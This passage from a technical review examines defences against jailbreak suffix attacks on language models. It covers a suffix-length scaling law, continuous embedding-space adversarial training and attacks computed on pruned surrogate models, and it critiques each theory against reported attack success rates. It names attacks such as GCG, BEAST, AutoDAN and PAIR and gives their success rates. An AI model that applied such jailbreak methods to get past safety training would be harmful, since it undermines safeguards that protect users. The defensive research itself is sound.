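The attack enters as a ridge-like penalty whose strength grows with the square of both the budget and the suffix's share of the prompt.

In one dimension, with covariance 1 and $N=M=10$, the constants are $\Gamma=1.1$ and $\psi=0.25$. Without an adversary, the limiting weight is $1/1.1=0.909$. It is below 1 because the average of 20 squared inputs fluctuates, and a smaller weight reduces the resulting error. With $\epsilon=1$, the limiting weight falls to $1/1.35=0.741$.

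These are the weights that minimise the upper bound. An upper bound can be loose by different amounts at different weights, so its lowest point need not be the lowest point of the loss beneath it. The frozen adversary of the two-stage proxy has the opposite problem, because its loss is a lower bound. Here the size of the error can be checked, because in one dimension the exact loss has a simple form. For $u\ge0$ it is

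$$L(u)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big(|uS-1|+u\epsilon A\big)^2,$$

where $S$ is the average of $x_i^2$ over the whole prompt and $A$ is the sum of $|x_i|$ over the suffix divided by $n$. Minimising it numerically gives the last row of this table.

| Training | Weight, $\epsilon=1$ | Exact robust loss | Weight, $\epsilon=3$ | Exact robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.909 | 0.202 | 0.909 | 0.933 |
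| Upper bound | 0.741 | 0.190 | 0.299 | 0.563 |
| Exact adversary | 0.79 | 0.187 | 0 | 0.500 |

At $\epsilon=1$ the upper bound shrinks the weight too much but achieves about four fifths of the possible improvement. At $\epsilon=3$ it doesn't shrink the weight enough, and the resulting model does worse than one that always predicts zero. Against the exact adversary, the best weight is zero for every budget above about 2.5. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in ordinary linear regression. The upper bound has no such threshold because it penalises only the square of the weight.

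This matters more in high dimensions. For $\Lambda=I$ and $\epsilon=\sqrt d$, the same kind of calculation shows that the exact adversary makes $U=0$ optimal once the suffix takes up more than roughly $\pi/(2d)$ of the prompt, which is only 8% in 20 dimensions. The weights that minimise the upper bound are also close to zero in 20 dimensions. With $N=M=10$, they are 0.0098 times the identity, compared with 0.49 without an adversary. So in the regime the theory assumes, a model becomes robust mostly by ignoring its prompt, which isn't a useful defence for a language model.

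### The suffix-length law

Fu and colleagues next ask how a model trained with suffixes of length $M_{\text{train}}$ performs against suffixes of length $M_{\text{test}}$. Putting $U_*$ into the upper bound for the test attack, and dropping a negative term, gives

$$R(M_{\text{test}})\le2\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big[\Lambda^3\big(\Gamma_{\text{test}}\Lambda+\epsilon^2\psi_{\text{test}}I\big)\big(\Gamma_{\text{train}}\Lambda+\epsilon^2\psi_{\text{train}}I\big)^{-2}+\Lambda\Big].$$

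The test attack contributes $\psi_{\text{test}}$, which grows like $M_{\text{test}}^2$. Training contributes $\psi_{\text{train}}$ squared in the denominator, which grows like $M_{\text{train}}^4$. If both suffixes are at most a constant multiple of $N$, the bound becomes

$$R\le O(d)+O\Big(\frac{d^2}{N}\Big)+O\Big(N^2\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\Big).$$

The last term depends on the suffix lengths through the fourth power of $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training suffix keeps this term unchanged. The paper therefore claims that training on suffixes of order $\sqrt M$ is enough against attacks of order $M$.

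The factor $N^2$ weakens that claim. The theorem allows the attack length $M_{\text{test}}$ to grow without limit only if the clean prompt length $N$ grows too. If $M_{\text{test}}$ and $N$ both equal $M$, the last term is $M^4/M_{\text{train}}^4$, and keeping it constant requires $M_{\text{train}}$ to grow in proportion to $M$, not $\sqrt M$. The square-root law therefore applies only when the clean prompt is fixed, and only over a limited range of attack lengths.

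The bound's other terms are also a weakness. A model that always predicts zero has a robust loss of $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}\,\Lambda$ against any suffix, whereas the theorem's bound is always above $2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Lambda$. In the one-dimensional example with $\epsilon=1$, the bound is 3.48, the true robust loss is 0.19, and always predicting zero gives 0.5. The theorem therefore can't show that the trained model is better than one that ignores its prompt. It is useful for suggesting which combination of lengths to test.

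### The test on five language models

Fu and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. They used GCG suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens in training, then attacked the resulting models with suffixes of eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens, which gave 48 success rates for each base model and attack. The test set had 100 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful if a judge model classified any of ten responses as harmful.

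For GCG, the attack used in training, the correlation between the success rate and $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ was above 0.7 for all five models. For attacks that the models had not trained against, it was often much weaker. These are the coefficients for two of the models:

| Attack at test time | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| BEAST | 0.26 | 0.58 |
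| GCQ | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| AmpleGCG | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| Zhu's AutoDAN | −0.12 | 0.16 |

The paper attributes the missing trend for AmpleGCG and AutoDAN to the success of the training, which reduced both attacks' success rates to nearly zero in most cases. This is plausible, because if the true success rate is 2%, a test on 100 requests has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, enough to hide any small trend. However, results too noisy to show a trend don't support the law either.

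BEAST succeeded often enough on Llama-3-8B to show a trend, so near-zero success rates do not explain its weak result. After the model was trained on 30-token suffixes, BEAST succeeded on 19% of requests with 5-token suffixes and 10% with 120-token suffixes. The rate fell with the longer suffixes, when it was expected to rise, although the difference is within sampling error. The paper suggests that the results for BEAST and GCQ were weak because training on one attack may not generalise to others. But a trend can extend to an unseen attack. When Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna and Qwen2.5 on BEAST, the correlations for GCG were 0.91 and 0.88.

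A high correlation for GCG shows that the success rate tends to rise with the ratio, but it does not confirm the square root. Any formula in which the success rate falls with longer training suffixes and rises with longer attack suffixes would correlate positively with these data. The p-values, some as small as $10^{-16}$, are also smaller than they should be, because their calculation treats the 48 points as independent when only six trained models produced them.

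Comparing individual runs is more informative. In a further experiment on a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, two runs used an attack suffix four times as long as the training suffix. The success rate was 30% with training length 5 and attack length 20, but 6% with lengths 20 and 80, so the plain ratio of the lengths cannot determine success. The square-root ratio does better. It is 0.45 both for lengths 5 and 5, where the rate was 11%, and for lengths 20 and 80, where it was 6%, and 100 requests are too few to tell those rates apart. This gives the law some support, but other formulas that give more weight to the training length would pass the same check. Fitting separate exponents to the two lengths would test the law directly.

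The trend also seems to come mainly from models trained on short suffixes. When Vicuna-13B was trained on 5-token suffixes, the attack success rate rose steadily from 11% to around 70% as the attack suffix grew. When it was trained on 20-token suffixes, the rate stayed between 6% and 12% at every length. On Mistral trained with 30-token suffixes, GCG succeeded less often with long suffixes (5%) than with short ones (11%). The theorem's constant terms allow for a plateau, but the law predicts no further change once a model reaches it.

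The practical advice holds despite these doubts. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of every suffix attack tested, up to 120 tokens long, by at least 30%. The law does not apply to attacks that rewrite the whole request. One of these, PAIR, succeeded against Vicuna 84% of the time before training and between 42% and 55% afterwards, with no clear dependence on the suffix length used in training.

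### Perturbing embeddings instead of tokens

Shorter suffixes reduce the compute needed for the discrete search, while continuous adversarial training, which Xhonneux and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, avoids the search altogether. A language model first converts every token to a vector, its embedding. In continuous adversarial training, the adversary shifts those vectors within a small $\ell_2$ ball, so PGD works again. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) reports training times of 13 to 16 minutes, against many hours for GCG, though the two set-ups differ.

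A shifted embedding usually corresponds to no token, so it isn't obvious why training on it should protect a model from attackers who can only type text. Fu and Wang describe their paper as the first theoretical analysis of this question. They add a trainable embedding matrix $W^E$ to the linear transformer. During training, the adversary perturbs the embeddings of all $N$ examples by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, it perturbs the original inputs of the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$. They again replace the training loss with a four-term upper bound, and prove that the solution $\theta_*$ satisfies

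$$R(\theta_*)\le O\Big(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\Big)+O(1),$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches different directions. The bound falls as $\epsilon$ rises, which they take as the explanation of why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the input.

The argument holds the embedding matrix fixed, but that matrix is trained too. Suppose the model multiplies its embeddings by 10 and divides its attention weights by 100 to compensate. Its predictions on clean prompts do not change, but a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ now has a tenth of its former effect. In one dimension, the best overall weight for a given embedding is

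$$\frac{1}{\Gamma+\epsilon^2/\sigma^2}.$$

With $N=20$ and $\epsilon=1$, this is 0.48 for $\sigma=1$ and 0.90 for $\sigma=10$, almost the same as without an adversary. Larger embeddings always lower the training loss, so no finite embedding matrix minimises it. The theorem describes the best attention weights for a given embedding, but does not show whether joint training would make the model robust or only make its embeddings larger. Measuring the embeddings of real models before and after continuous training would show whether they grow in practice.

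The bound also suggests that neither very large nor very small singular values are good for robustness. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the variance of the singular values to continuous training, and call the result ER-CAT. They tested continuous training with and without the penalty on six models, with $\epsilon=0.05$. The table gives the success rate of GCG and, as a measure of usefulness, how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older reference model.

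| Model | GCG success: original | Continuous | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | Continuous | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
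| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Continuous adversarial training transfers to real token attacks. It also reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 64% to 8%, a result that a theory about suffixes does not cover. However, it makes some models much less useful, especially Mistral.

The comparison with ER-CAT is weaker evidence for the theory. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in ordinary continuous training but 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral kept more of their usefulness under ER-CAT. On Llama-3.1-8B, ER-CAT improved protection against GCG by one point but lowered the win rate by 16 points. Changing the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect on either measure. Fu and Wang suggest that the optimiser cancels the change because it rescales gradients, but this would happen only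 if the penalty already dominated the gradient of the embedding weights. An experiment that changed only the penalty, including a run with it set to zero, would show whether the singular values matter.

### Attacks computed on a pruned copy

In latent adversarial training, which is closely related to continuous training, the adversary perturbs the hidden states of an intermediate layer. Each attack still needs several passes through the model. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight PGD steps account for about two thirds of the computation. To reduce this computation, they run the attack on a pruned copy of the model and apply the resulting perturbation to the full model.

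The copy lacks some of the neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks, which contain about two thirds of the model's parameters. To choose which neurons to keep, He and colleagues score each one by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then summing the absolute values over a small set of clean training data. Neurons with high scores are active and strongly affect the loss. Unlike the frozen adversary, the pruned copy produces a new attack at every step, but the training loss is still a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

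An approximation theorem limits how much the attack loses. Let $G_s$ be the difference between the progress that the full model's gradient would make at PGD step $s$ and the progress made with the copy's gradient. Under local smoothness conditions and with high probability, over $K$ steps of size $\eta$,

$$\sum_{s=1}^KG_s\le C\eta\sum_{s=1}^KM_s+o(K\eta),\qquad M_s=\Big(\sum_{j\ \text{pruned}}w_{s,j}\Big)^{1/2},$$

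where $w_{s,j}$ is the squared product of activation and gradient for neuron $j$. Removing a random quarter of the neurons removes a quarter of the total $w$ on average, so $M_s$ is about half of its largest possible value. If the quarter with the lowest scores holds only 1% of the total, $M_s$ is a tenth of that value. The theorem supports the scoring rule, but it doesn't say how much pruning is safe, because the constant $C$ is unknown. The scores also come from clean data, whereas $M_s$ depends on the neurons that matter during the attack.

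He and colleagues tested the method on models turned into text classifiers, so their results do not cover refusals or open-ended answers. On film reviews, GCG succeeded 26% of the time against a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on attacks from an unpruned model. When the attacks came from a copy with a quarter of its neurons removed, the rate was 33%, and each training step needed 20% less computation. With half removed, the rate was 89%, close to the 97% of an undefended model. The choice of neurons was just as important. When a random quarter was removed, the rate was 95%, so the training had almost no effect. An inaccurate copy produces perturbations that barely harm the full model, which then learns nothing from them.

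The full method combines 25% pruning with a defence that trains only small low-rank edits to the hidden states. This table compares it with latent training, continuous training, and R2D2, which trains on a regularly refreshed pool of discrete attacks. Each cell gives the GCG success rate on film reviews and the computation per training step, in trillions of operations.

| Model | R2D2 | Continuous | Latent | Pruned copy and low-rank edits |
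|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58%, 3,750 | 8%, 185 | 2%, 167 | 15%, 140 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 35%, 331 | 35%, 76 | 10%, 66 | 26%, 39 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 19%, 162 | 19%, 32 | 14%, 29 | 33%, 20 |

In these tests, latent training protected the models from a token-level attack better than R2D2 did and used far less computation, although He and colleagues note that R2D2 might improve with more rounds. The combined method needed on average 30% less computation than latent training but was less robust on all three models. When it was used on Qwen, an attack that tries random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% for GCG. GCG had therefore not found the worst perturbations of that model, and its success rate is lower than what an attacker could achieve. He and colleagues suggest that random suffixes exploit a bias towards one of the two classes.
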